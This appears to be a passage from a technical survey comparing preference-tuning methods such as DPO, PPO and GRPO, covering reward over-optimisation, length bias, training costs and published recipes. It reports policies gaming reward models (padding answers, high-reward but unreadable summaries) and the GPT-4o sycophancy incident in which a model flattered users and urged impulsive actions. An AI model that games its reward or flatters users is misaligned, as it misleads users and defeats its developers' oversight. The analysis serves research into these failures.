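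Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) found in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* that a few tokens account for much of the lost probability. After they trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO, most tokens' log-probabilities had changed by less than 2.5, but the biggest drop within an answer was typically about 10. A drop of 10 in one token's log-probability makes the whole answer about 22,000 times less likely if the other tokens stay the same. Because most tokens change much less, the policy can keep most of what was good about the answer.

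Their remedy, N-DPO, averages log-probabilities over an answer's tokens and adds a penalty for changing the pair's total probability:

penalty = λ · ( log( ( P(y_w) + P(y_l) ) / ( P_ref(y_w) + P_ref(y_l) ) ) )²

As in ORPO, P is the typical per-token probability. If the answers in the worked case are single tokens, the penalty is 1.45λ for the displaced policy and 0.01λ for the intended one. Im and colleagues compared N-DPO with the SFT term and with DPO-Positive, which also adds a term to support the chosen answer. The table shows length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores and the average change on seven tests of knowledge and common sense, in percentage points:

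| Training on UltraFeedback | Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama, other tests | Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | – | 18.2% | – |
| DPO | 21.7% | −3.3 | 23.7% | −2.8 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 4.1% | +0.5 | 20.1% | +3.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 15.9% | +1.4 | 18.2% | +0.8 |
| N-DPO | 25.0% | +3.0 | 25.5% | −1.0 |

The SFT term sharply lowered Llama's AlpacaEval score. One likely reason is that many of UltraFeedback's chosen answers come from weaker models, so imitating them makes a strong model worse. Zephyr's developers saw a milder version of this when they ran SFT on the dataset's best answers. The SFT term is therefore a safer remedy when the chosen answers are better than what the policy already writes. N-DPO avoids this problem, but it adds another setting to tune, and the evidence for it comes from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

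*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence in the objective from which DPO is derived.

### Over-optimising a reward model

To measure over-optimisation, researchers need to know the true reward, and human labels are too expensive to collect at every stage of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its verdicts. Then they used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy on a proxy's scores and checked the policy's answers with the large model. The proxy's score kept rising, while the true score rose, peaked and fell. The true score followed this formula:

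gain in true score = d · ( a − b log d ), where d = √KL

Here KL is the policy's divergence from its starting point, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. If a = 1 and b = 0.4, for example, the gain peaks at 1.8 when the divergence is about 20 and returns to zero at about 148. If b is 0.3 instead, the gain peaks at 3.1 when the divergence is about 106. In the experiments, a was nearly the same for every proxy and b was lower for larger ones. A larger reward model therefore allows more training before quality declines and gives a higher peak.

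Selecting answers by their scores explains part of the curve. Suppose a reward model's score is the true reward plus random noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 above average is then, on average, only 1 above average in true reward. Such noise makes real gains smaller than they look, but it never makes quality fall. Quality falls only if the reward model also makes a worse kind of error, such as badly overrating answers unlike those it was trained on.

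The KL penalty gave less protection than its role in RLHF suggests. Gao and colleagues found that the true score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty left that relationship unchanged and stopped the policy sooner, much as ending the run early would have. They warn that this result may be sensitive to PPO's settings. Reward models also needed enough preference data, and those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

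These were models from the GPT-3 family. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a similar test with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of the raters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They also asked how far a policy can safely move given the amount of preference data. In their theory, the greatest possible gain is roughly proportional to

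√( min( K, log M ) )

where K is the KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons. Once K exceeds log M, moving further brings no more real improvement and risks over-optimisation. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

The researchers varied M from 600 to 300,000, and the peak gain grew with √(log M) as predicted, but for the smallest proxy, growth with log M fitted almost as well. They selected or reweighted answers from a stored pool of 8,192 per prompt rather than training policies. Gao and colleagues had found that PPO moves much further in KL divergence than this kind of selection for the same improvement, so the exact limit probably does not apply to PPO.

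An obvious remedy is to collect new comparisons on the trained policy's answers and retrain the reward model, as Christiano and colleagues had done with simulated robots. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated this cycle four times, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the rater. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round but did not disappear, and for most versions the gains diminished after three rounds. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked best. Some policies that over-optimised early never recovered, and restarting each round from the SFT model was safer. The policy had only 410 million parameters and the reward models 70 or 160 million, so larger models may need a different number of rounds.

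Another remedy, from *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), is to train several reward models and combine their scores cautiously, for instance by using the lowest. An answer that exploits one model's mistake then gains little unless the others make the same mistake.

### The same curve without a reward model

Direct methods produce the same curve, which is surprising because they have no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell, and Gao and colleagues' formula fitted the win rates well.

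When β was low, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter policies performed best after training on a quarter of the data. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately. IPO declined less than DPO and SLiC, as its finite target would suggest, and the largest IPO model showed little or no decline.

Preference comparisons leave most of the policy undetermined. In Xu and colleagues' three-answer example, DPO's loss could reach its minimum with most of the probability on an answer missing from the data. In RLHF, an error in the reward model harms the policy only if reinforcement learning finds and exploits it. A direct method uses the same network for the implicit reward and the policy, so an error about an unseen answer changes the policy immediately.

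*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) distinguishes DPO's overfitting to the dataset from PPO's exploitation of a reward model. DPO did better in the paper's own comparison because PPO over-optimised severely.

This distinction affects the choice of remedy, because a better reward model can't help a method that doesn't use one. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) corrects for the mismatch between the stored answers and those the current policy would write. At β = 0.01, every earlier direct method it tested except χPO over-optimised. The corrected version of DPO didn't over-optimise, and it stayed much closer to the reference model.

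Rafailov and colleagues also found that two of DPO's training statistics, the loss and the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs, were only weakly related to win rate among models of the same size. PPO's rewards can be misleading too, since Huang and colleagues' failed runs earned high rewards but produced unreadable summaries. With either method, developers therefore have to sample answers from intermediate versions of the policy and judge them.

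### Why answers get longer

Raters often prefer longer answers, sometimes with good reason, since these can contain more information. If a reward model learns to associate length with quality, the policy can easily raise its score by producing longer answers.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of PPO's improvement came from this. They trained Llama 7B on three preference datasets and compared the rewards of answers of similar length before and after training. They also trained a policy on a reward that ignored content and depended only on how close an answer was to a target length. Win rates are against the SFT model, with language models as judges:

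| Preference data | Average tokens, SFT → PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | PPO's win rate | Length-only win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (questions, human labels) | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange (technical questions, votes) | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD (dialogue, synthetic labels) | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

A reward that measured only length, not quality, did as well as a learned reward model. The judges' bias towards length can't fully explain this result. On WebGPT, the length-only policy's answers averaged 118 tokens, while the longest of eight SFT answers averaged 141 and won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty blocked easy ways to add length, such as repetition, so the policy had to become more descriptive.

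"A Long Way to Go" traces most of RLHF's bias toward long answers to the reward models. On WebGPT, balancing the training pairs by length removed the correlation between reward and length, but it also cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. This suggests that the model had mostly learned to prefer longer answers. In some runs, a stronger KL penalty or an explicit length penalty made answers shorter than ordinary PPO's, but the reward was always lower too. Length penalties often stopped training from working at all.

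DPO learns the same bias from the same kind of data. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) showed that answers got longer throughout DPO training, even after the win rate stopped improving.

DPO's formula may worsen the bias toward long answers, because its implicit reward sums the changes in log-probability over all of an answer's tokens. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives a proof that the loss is sensitive to length, and its corrected version of DPO produced answers 10 to 40% shorter while improving performance. SimPO's averaging over tokens is another way to remove this effect.

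Rafailov and colleagues found that response length predicted the implicit reward much better for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the two larger ones. They suggest that a model with little capacity falls back on simple features such as length. Correcting for length during training changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, but the policy still over-optimised, so length is only one of the features a policy can exploit.

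A length correction in the evaluation can reverse a ranking. These AlpacaEval 2 scores come from Sun's comparison:

| Model | Method | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | DPO | 39.5% | 41.8% | 1,909 |
| Llama 3 8B | SimPO | 37.7% | 44.0% | 1,763 |
| Gemma 2 9B | DPO | 70.4% | 66.9% | 1,900 |
| Gemma 2 9B | SimPO | 66.1% | 73.1% | 1,754 |

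DPO's answers were only 8% longer, but on both models DPO won by the raw score and lost by the corrected one. A claim that one method beats the other therefore means little without specifying the score.

### PPO's own instabilities

PPO can also fail for reasons largely unrelated to the reward model's quality. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) describes basic PPO as unstable and prone to "pattern collapse", in which the policy produces a narrow range of high-scoring responses. Rescaling or clipping the rewards and advantages made training steadier. But some settings that looked stable still showed the trends that precede a collapse, which suggests they had only delayed it.

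*OpenRLHF* (2024), a widely used training program, applies many such measures. It normalises rewards and advantages, uses a lower learning rate for the policy than for the critic, and freezes the policy at the start of training so the critic can learn first. It also initialises the critic with the reward model's parameters, as OpenAI had done.

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) shows that this starting point can make answers with long chains of reasoning collapse in length. The reward model learned to score finished answers, while the critic has to predict the final reward from a partial one. If the critic gives an answer a low score because it is unfinished, its early predictions are too low. Suppose an answer is always on course for a reward of 1, and an untrained critic predicts 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 at four successive points. With λ = 1, the advantages are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4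 and 0.2, although all four should be zero. Training then favours the early tokens most, and the policy's answers get shorter until it no longer reasons at length.

The remedy is to train the critic before PPO starts updating the policy. The developers hold the policy fixed, sample answers from it and train the critic on the resulting rewards until its predictions are accurate. *VAPO* (2025) reports the same failure and uses the same remedy.

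*VAPO* also addresses the fading influence of the final reward in long answers. With the usual λ of 0.95, a gap between the final reward and the critic's prediction carries only 0.6% of its weight 100 tokens earlier, and almost none 1,000 tokens earlier. *VAPO* calculates advantages separately for the critic and the policy, so that the final reward can reach the critic's early predictions undiminished.

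RLOO and GRPO avoid these errors because they have no critic, though GRPO introduces other biases by dividing by length and standard deviation. PPO's critic problems now have known solutions, but each adds a step or setting that a developer can get wrong. This helps explain why competent teams have reported such different results with PPO.

### When the preferences are wrong

The remedies so far assume that the preferences describe what developers want. That assumption failed for a GPT-4o update that OpenAI finished rolling out in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025. Users soon noticed that the new version flattered them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

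OpenAI trains its models with reinforcement learning on several weighted reward signals. One update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It says changes to how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations may also have contributed. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated the causes.

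Adding a new reward signal can make training favour flattery over honesty, even when the signal is useful on average. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while user feedback scores them 0.2 and 1.0. The flattering answer gets the higher combined score once user feedback makes up more than a third of the total weight.

Switching algorithms would not have solved this, because optimisation amplifies even a slight bias in the preferences. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give an honest answer and a flattering one, and 55% of raters prefer the flattering one. The implied reward gap is log(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.2. At β = 0.1, the best policy for both RLHF and DPO gives the flattering answer about 7 times as often as the honest one. At β = 0.02, InstructGPT's setting, the factor is more than 20,000. IPO with τ = 0.1 would still favour the flattering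 answer, but only by a factor of about 1.6. KTO, which can train directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, would learn from the same biased labels.

OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve launches measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the model in a trial and seemed to like it. Such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, so they shared the bias of the new training signal. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the model because of the positive results from users, a decision it later called wrong.

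People disagree about whether thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks belong in training. OpenAI says the signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, considers any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. One compromise is to use thumbs-down clicks to find failures and leave thumbs-up clicks out of the reward, though users may also click thumbs-down on honest answers they dislike.

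In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In the later post, it said it would also add sycophancy tests to its approval process and block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user trials look good.

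## How much simpler and cheaper the direct methods are

Advocates of DPO cite its lower cost as well as its quality. The savings depend on which method it replaces and whether suitable preference pairs already exist.

| Method | Models in memory | Models trained | New answers during training? | Main settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, reference model, reward model, critic | Policy, critic | Yes | β, two learning rates, ε, λ, batch size, updates per batch, sampling temperature |
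| GRPO or RLOO | Policy, reference model, reward model | Policy | Yes | β, learning rate, answers per prompt, batch size, sampling temperature; ε for GRPO |
| Online DPO | Policy, reference model, reward model or judge | Policy | Yes | β, learning rate, answers per prompt, sampling temperature |
| Offline DPO | Policy, reference model | Policy | No | β, learning rate, passes over the data |
| SimPO | Policy | Policy | No | β, γ, learning rate, passes over the data |

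If the reward comes from a learned model, someone also has to train that model first.

### Memory for an 8-billion-parameter model

These estimates assume that every model in the table has 8 billion parameters and that training updates all of the policy's weights. A frozen model needs memory only for its weights, which take 16 GB at 16-bit precision (2 bytes per weight). A trained model also needs a 2-byte gradient and two 4-byte running averages for the Adam optimiser for each weight, which brings the total to 12 bytes per parameter, or 96 GB.

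| Method | Trained models | Frozen models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2 | 2 | 224 GB |
| GRPO, RLOO or online DPO, with a reward model | 1 | 2 | 128 GB |
| Offline DPO | 1 | 1 | 112 GB |
| SimPO | 1 | 0 | 96 GB |

DPO needs half as much memory as PPO but only an eighth less than GRPO. Many programs keep a 32-bit copy of the trained weights, which adds 32 GB for each trained model. Frozen models are easier to accommodate because developers can compress them or run them on separate machines (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026, *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*).

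These totals leave out the intermediate results that a network stores while it processes text. DPO processes a chosen and a rejected answer for each pair, and Tülu 3 reduced peak memory by running the two through the model separately. Online methods also need memory for generation, because the model stores a set of numbers for every token it has read or written. By Besta and colleagues' formula, a model with 32 layers and an internal width of 4,096 stores about 0.5 MB per token, so 64 answers of 2,000 tokens, prompts included, take 67 GB. Llama 3 8B needs a quarter of that because of its design.

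Offline DPO can also train without the reference model in memory. Neither the reference model nor the answers change, so a developer can calculate the model's log-probabilities in advance and store two numbers per pair. For 60,000 pairs, these numbers take up about half a megabyte and replace 16 GB of weights, which reduces DPO's total to 96 GB, the same as SimPO's. This saves about 14% of memory in full fine-tuning, where the gradients and Adam's averages take up most of the space. Lambert's figure of 50% of peak memory is right for the weights alone. The saving is larger in absolute terms for large models. *Tulu 3* reports using this method for its 70-billion-parameter model, whose reference copy would take 140 GB.

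### Why generation takes so long

A network can process all the tokens of an existing answer at once. When it writes a new answer, each token depends on the ones before it, so 1,000 tokens take 1,000 steps in sequence. At every step the processor has to read all the model's weights from memory. An H100, a widely used graphics processor, can read about 3.35 terabytes per second, so reading 16 GB of weights takes about 5 milliseconds. For a 1,000-token answer, reading the weights alone therefore takes about 5 seconds on one H100.

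In Ivison and colleagues' PPO runs, generation took more than 95% of the time, so removing the critic would shorten training by less than 5% and would mainly save memory. Generating many answers together is faster because one reading of the weights serves all of them. When the researchers generated 512 answers at a time instead of 64, a run took 12 hours instead of 60, but the average benchmark score fell from 61.7 to 61.1. DPO had scored 61.0 with the same preference data, so the faster run lost most of PPO's lead. The larger batches also made training unstable until the researchers recalculated the critic's predictions before each update.

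Unequal answer lengths waste more time. If 63 answers stop within 500 tokens and the last runs to 4,000, the program spends seven eighths of the generation time on one answer. Besta and colleagues describe two remedies. The program can score finished answers while it is still writing the long ones, or it can train asynchronously, generating on one group of processors while another updates the policy. This removes the waiting, though the program must still generate every answer. Asynchronous training uses slightly old answers, but the semi-online DPO experiments found that this often does little harm.

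In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) trained agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. Although training could use answers from policies up to four versions old, generation still took about 80% of GRPO's processor time. When generation takes this much of the time, a critic can reduce total computation by extracting more information from each attempt. PPO with 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512, using 91 GPU-hours (hours of running one graphics processor) instead of 342. With 2,048 attempts per update, the two scored about the same, and GRPO needed 18–29% less computation. The result may not carry over to preference tuning, because the critic could see each task's grading tests. Wei and colleagues also ran each setting only once.

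Asynchronous training also takes more engineering. The generating program needs regular copies of the new weights, and it may calculate slightly different probabilities from the training program for the same token. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes reinforcement learning at the leading developers as mostly a problem of engineering, stability and throughput. DPO, by contrast, can run in an ordinary SFT program with a different loss.

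### Measured training times

Ivison and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter policy with PPO in three days on 256 Google TPU v3 chips. Training the reward model took about another 10 hours, while the whole DPO run took 9. For Tülu 3, PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO about 4 hours on one, and the two models' scores were similar.

In Li's 2026 study, the reinforcement learning method was a GRPO variant with a verifiable reward, so there was no reward model to train or run. The GRPO variant used two H100s and DPO used one.

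| Study and model | Direct method | Reinforcement learning | Ratio of hardware time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivison and colleagues, 13B | DPO, 9 hours | PPO, 72 hours, plus 10 for the reward model | About 9, if the hardware was the same |
| *Tulu 3* | DPO, 4 hours | PPO, 28 hours on twice the hardware | 14 |
| Li, 0.5B | DPO, 4 minutes | GRPO variant, 183 minutes on twice the hardware | About 90 |
| Li, 1.5B | DPO, 20 minutes | GRPO variant, 84 minutes on twice the hardware | About 8 |

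Li reports that reinforcement learning took 46 times as long at 0.5 billion parameters, but this ratio doesn't account for the second processor. It is also a poor guide because the larger model finished in less than half the time of the smaller one, so something other than model size, perhaps the length of the answers, must have slowed the smaller run.

*Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO training on 64 H100s took 61 hours for a 0.8-billion-parameter model and 90 hours for a 9-billion-parameter model. The larger model was eleven times the size but took only about 50% longer, so sequential generation and other overheads evidently mattered more than arithmetic. Its run used 5,760 GPU-hours, compared with 80 for the final DPO run of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, though the data and goals were very different.

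DPO still takes more computation than SFT. Besta and colleagues estimate that the backward pass, which calculates the gradients, takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. By that estimate, SFT takes as much computation as 3 forward passes per answer. DPO takes as much as 8 per pair, because each of the two answers also needs a forward pass through the reference model. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) reports a similar ratio, with about 11 hours for SFT and 33 for DPO on one H100. Its GRPO runs needed four H100s.

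SimPO doesn't run a reference model, so it should need a quarter less computation than DPO. In Li's runs, it took 14 minutes instead of 20 at 1.5 billion parameters, but 330 instead of 360 at 7 billion. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) reports about 4,130 seconds per pass through the data for both methods on Llama 3 8B. Storing the reference model's log-probabilities also removes most of the theoretical difference. Over three passes through the data, it reduces DPO's computation from 24 units per pair to 20, compared with 18 for SimPO.

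### The cost of tuning

Ivison and colleagues list 21 settings for PPO, although they varied only a few. They also compared five open PPO programs on eight design choices, such as whether to normalise rewards. No two programs matched on all eight, and the only choice common to all five was normalising the advantages. A developer who copies PPO settings from one program to another may therefore get different results.

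The hyperparameter search for DPO covered three values of β and three learning rates. Running all nine combinations in full, at 9 hours each, would take 81 hours, so a developer can tune DPO quite thoroughly in about the time it takes to train one reward model and one PPO policy.

Skipping that tuning can be expensive in quality. The developers of Tülu 3 tested algorithms on an early SFT model that scored 55.7 on average. Ordinary DPO, SimPO and PPO all scored below it at the one or two settings tried. A version of DPO that averages log-probabilities over tokens did better, but only at some settings:

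| Learning rate | β | Passes over the data | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 | 3 | 46.8 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 | 3 | 53.4 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10 | 3 | 55.2 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 15 | 3 | 55.7 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 | 3 | 56.1 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 | 1 | 57.3 |

The best settings also change with the data. For the 70-billion-parameter model, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ scored higher than 2 × 10⁻⁷ on one set of pairs (72.7 vs. 71.2) and lower on another (71.1 vs. 74.4). The final run took 19 hours on 64 H100s, or about 1,200 GPU-hours, so even a short search at this size takes a lot of compute.

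### The cost of the pairs

Published training times for offline DPO usually exclude the time spent making the dataset. For example, the 9 hours reported by Ivison and colleagues don't include writing and rating UltraFeedback's answers. Anyone can download that dataset for free, but a developer with new prompts or different standards has to pay for new preference pairs.

Some preference pairs take little work to make. According to Lambert, the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took chosen answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Each prompt needs two answers but no judge, because the developers assume the larger model's answer is better.

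Pairs generated by the policy cost more and go out of date as it changes. *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024) describes two rounds of DPO on new pairs, with 16 answers per prompt scored by a reward model. The developers recalculated the stored log-probabilities before each round. With as many prompts as UltraFeedback, one such round would produce nearly a million answers, about 16 times as many as Ivison and colleagues' PPO run generated. Each answer would be cheaper than in PPO, because the policy doesn't change during the round and the program can generate answers in very large batches. Even so, repeated rounds can remove much of DPO's cost advantage.

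Making or using fewer preference pairs is one way to save computation. Zhang and colleagues cut computation to about a third by choosing prompts before generating most of the answers. They can leave the reference model out of their estimate of a pair's value, because it hardly affects the estimate as long as the policy stays close to the reference model.

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested a different selection method. It generated answers first, kept the prompts on which the policy was least certain, and then kept the pairs with the largest gaps in implicit reward. Across four models with up to 7 billion parameters, it brought no consistent gain in win rate over random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It did help Gemma 2B when that model was trained for harmlessness. With random pairs, the model's accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by about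 10 points on average because some runs collapsed, while with selected pairs it stayed the same.

The two results are compatible, since Oh and colleagues' method must generate all the answers before discarding any. But researchers disagree about which pairs are useful. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends pairs with small gaps, because they are hard for the model to rank. Random choice is therefore an important baseline for any selection method.

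### Agents that search the web

Online training is especially expensive for research agents, which answer a question through many web searches. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent with GRPO for 50 steps. Each step took 20 to 30 minutes, and the searches cost about $350. They estimate that two other projects spent more than $2,900 and $4,300 on searches for online training. Bursts of searches can also exceed a search provider's limits and make training fail.

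They then trained an agent entirely offline, with SFT on 33,000 records of successful research followed by DPO on 21,000 pairs. To make the pairs, they had the SFT model attempt each task several times and a language model score the attempts, then paired the two best with the two worst. DPO raised the agent's scores on all six benchmarks, for example from 47.6% to 51.5% on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants.

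Zhou and colleagues put the search cost of offline training at zero, but that excludes the searches used to create the data. Their questions took about 11 tool calls each, so 33,000 records represent roughly 370,000 calls. At their price of $1 per thousand searches, that would be about $370 if every call were a search, slightly more than the GRPO test. But a developer pays for the records once and can reuse them in every later run, or share them, as Zhou and colleagues did. Online training incurs new search costs in each run.

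Neither the offline agent nor WebExplorer, an online-trained agent of the same size, was clearly better, since each scored higher on three of the six benchmarks. On BrowseComp-ZH, a set of hard search questions in Chinese, DPO added 2.4 points to the offline agent's score. Online reinforcement learning raised the score of a 30-billion-parameter agent, WebSailor-v2, from 28.3% to 44.1%, but left the 9-billion-parameter DeepDive at about 15%. The more expensive online training can therefore produce a much larger improvement than DPO, or none at all.

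## Which methods developers have chosen, and their reasons

Published training recipes show how developers weighed quality against cost for particular models. They are weaker evidence than controlled comparisons, because each recipe also reflects the developer's data, hardware and existing software. But they cover much larger models than most experiments do, and some developers explain their choices.

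### From PPO to DPO, and back to reinforcement learning

*Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) traces these recipes from InstructGPT's three stages in 2022 to the groups of specialist models that developers train today. Meta's 2023 recipe for Llama 2 Chat stayed close to InstructGPT's. Meta trained the model in rounds, mostly with rejection sampling, in which the policy wrote several answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best one, and SFT trained the policy to imitate it. Meta added PPO only in the final round.

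Meta switched to DPO for Llama 3 in 2024 because, according to its report, DPO needed less compute than PPO for large models and did better on instruction-following tests such as IFEval. The instruction-following result fits Ivison and colleagues' controlled study, in which PPO seems to have scored lower than DPO on IFEval but higher on other benchmarks. NVIDIA also used DPO for Nemotron 4 340B, so by mid-2024 DPO had worked on some of the largest open models.

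Many people in the industry still thought PPO was better. Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, a 2024 newsletter article, mentions off-the-record claims that PPO could beat DPO by "well more than 5% on average", though on unspecified benchmarks. The newsletter's author had worked on Ivison and colleagues' comparison, which found a much smaller lead for PPO. He found the PPO models long-winded and "a little unhinged", despite their high length-controlled AlpacaEval scores.

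Tülu 3 (November 2024) used both DPO and PPO. The two gave similar scores on preference data, so its developers chose DPO, which needs less compute. They then ran PPO with verifiable rewards on mathematics and checkable instructions, where a program could score new answers without a reward model.

DeepSeek made reinforcement learning the main part of training for DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025). It first trained R1-Zero by applying GRPO to a pretrained model without SFT, to produce examples of reasoning. To train R1 itself, it ran SFT on reasoning examples, then GRPO on reasoning tasks, then SFT on selected answers, and finally GRPO again. Only the last stage used preference rewards, for open-ended requests.

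Developers have since begun using far more compute for reinforcement learning. Lambert estimates that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 took about 5% as many GPU-hours as pretraining. For Beam, a model Reflection released in October 2026, it took at least 1.7 times as many. This probably weakens the case for DPO at large companies, because its simplicity matters less to a developer that has already built the software and hardware to generate millions of answers for other tasks. Lambert expects this investment to lead developers back to reinforcement learning for preference tuning as well.

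### DPO in the recipes of 2025 and 2026

The developers of SmolLM3 (July 2025) and Olmo 3 (November 2025) still used DPO for their reasoning models, applying it after SFT on reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer. *Olmo 3* (2025) explains that more SFT on a stronger model's traces made the policy worse, but the same traces were still useful as the chosen responses in preference pairs. The rejected responses came from a much smaller model, following the Delta Learning idea.

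These pairs can also teach unintended behaviour. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often Olmo 3 7B agreed with users sycophantically at each stage of training. The rate more than doubled after DPO, and the later reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards did not undo the increase. The DPO data contained 125,000 pairs from a large and a small Qwen model, 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model and 10,000 multi-turn pairs. Training on only the judged pairs produced less sycophancy than training on only the Qwen pairs. One plausible explanation is that the policy learns everything that distinguishes the large model from the small one, not just quality.

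*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a different problem with the same kind of data. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. After an ordinary DPO run, it scored lower on benchmarks than the SFT model it started from, even though training converged. The same recipe had worked on a model without separate experts. The developers suspected the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly across the experts, because they had set these up for the much higher learning rates of earlier stages. After they switched the mechanisms off, DPO improved the answers and preserved reasoning.

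NVIDIA used different methods within its Nemotron 3 family. For the text model, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) lists SFT, reinforcement learning in many environments at once, and then RLHF. For the version that also handles images and video, *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) adds a direct preference-tuning stage before reinforcement learning. Its loss combines DPO, which learns from the contrast between two answers, with binary classifier optimisation (BCO), which learns from a good-or-bad label on each answer separately. The model generated several answers to visual questions, and the labels recorded whether each final answer was correct.

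Liquid AI's LFM2 models, which have 0.35 to 8.3 billion parameters, are small enough to run on phones and laptops. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) says the company chose direct methods for "a strong trade-off between model capabilities and iteration speed". For each of about a million conversations, the SFT model wrote five new answers, and a jury of language models scored them alongside the existing ones. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one, and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. In a tie, the developers kept the SFT model's own answer, to stay closer to what that model would naturally write. After filtering, about 700,000 pairs remained.

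This data, which Lambert calls semi-online, was offline by the definitions used here, because the policy wrote its answers once, before preference training began. The developers then merged the weights of several trained versions instead of sampling new answers.

LFM2's basic loss is length-normalised DPO, which Tülu 3 also used:

loss = −log σ( (β / |y_w|) · log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − (β / |y_l|) · log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) )

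Ordinary DPO adds up the log-ratios of an answer's tokens, while the length-normalised version averages them. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) says averaging removes long answers' artificial advantage and makes training more stable. Suppose a 200-token answer has a total log-ratio of 10, and a 50-token answer has one of 5. Ordinary DPO at β = 0.1 gives them implicit rewards of 1.0 and 0.5. At LFM2's β of 5, the length-normalised rewards are 0.25 and 0.5, so the shorter answer now scores higher. For a 50-token answer, a β of 5 with averaging gives each token the same weight as a β of 0.1 with summing.

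### Training specialists and merging them

Most recipes before 2026 trained one model on everything, one stage after another. Xiaomi's developers describe the difficulty in *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026): improving one skill often makes others worse. Their alternative has three stages:

1. SFT gives the model basic abilities in every area.
2. Separate copies of the model train on different areas, such as mathematics, coding, web search and safety. These become the teachers.
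3. One student model writes answers to prompts from all the areas, and the teacher for each area scores every token. This is on-policy distillation.

The score works as an advantage, as in reinforcement learning:

advantage of token t = log( π_teacher(y_t | x, earlier tokens) / π(y_t | x, earlier tokens) )

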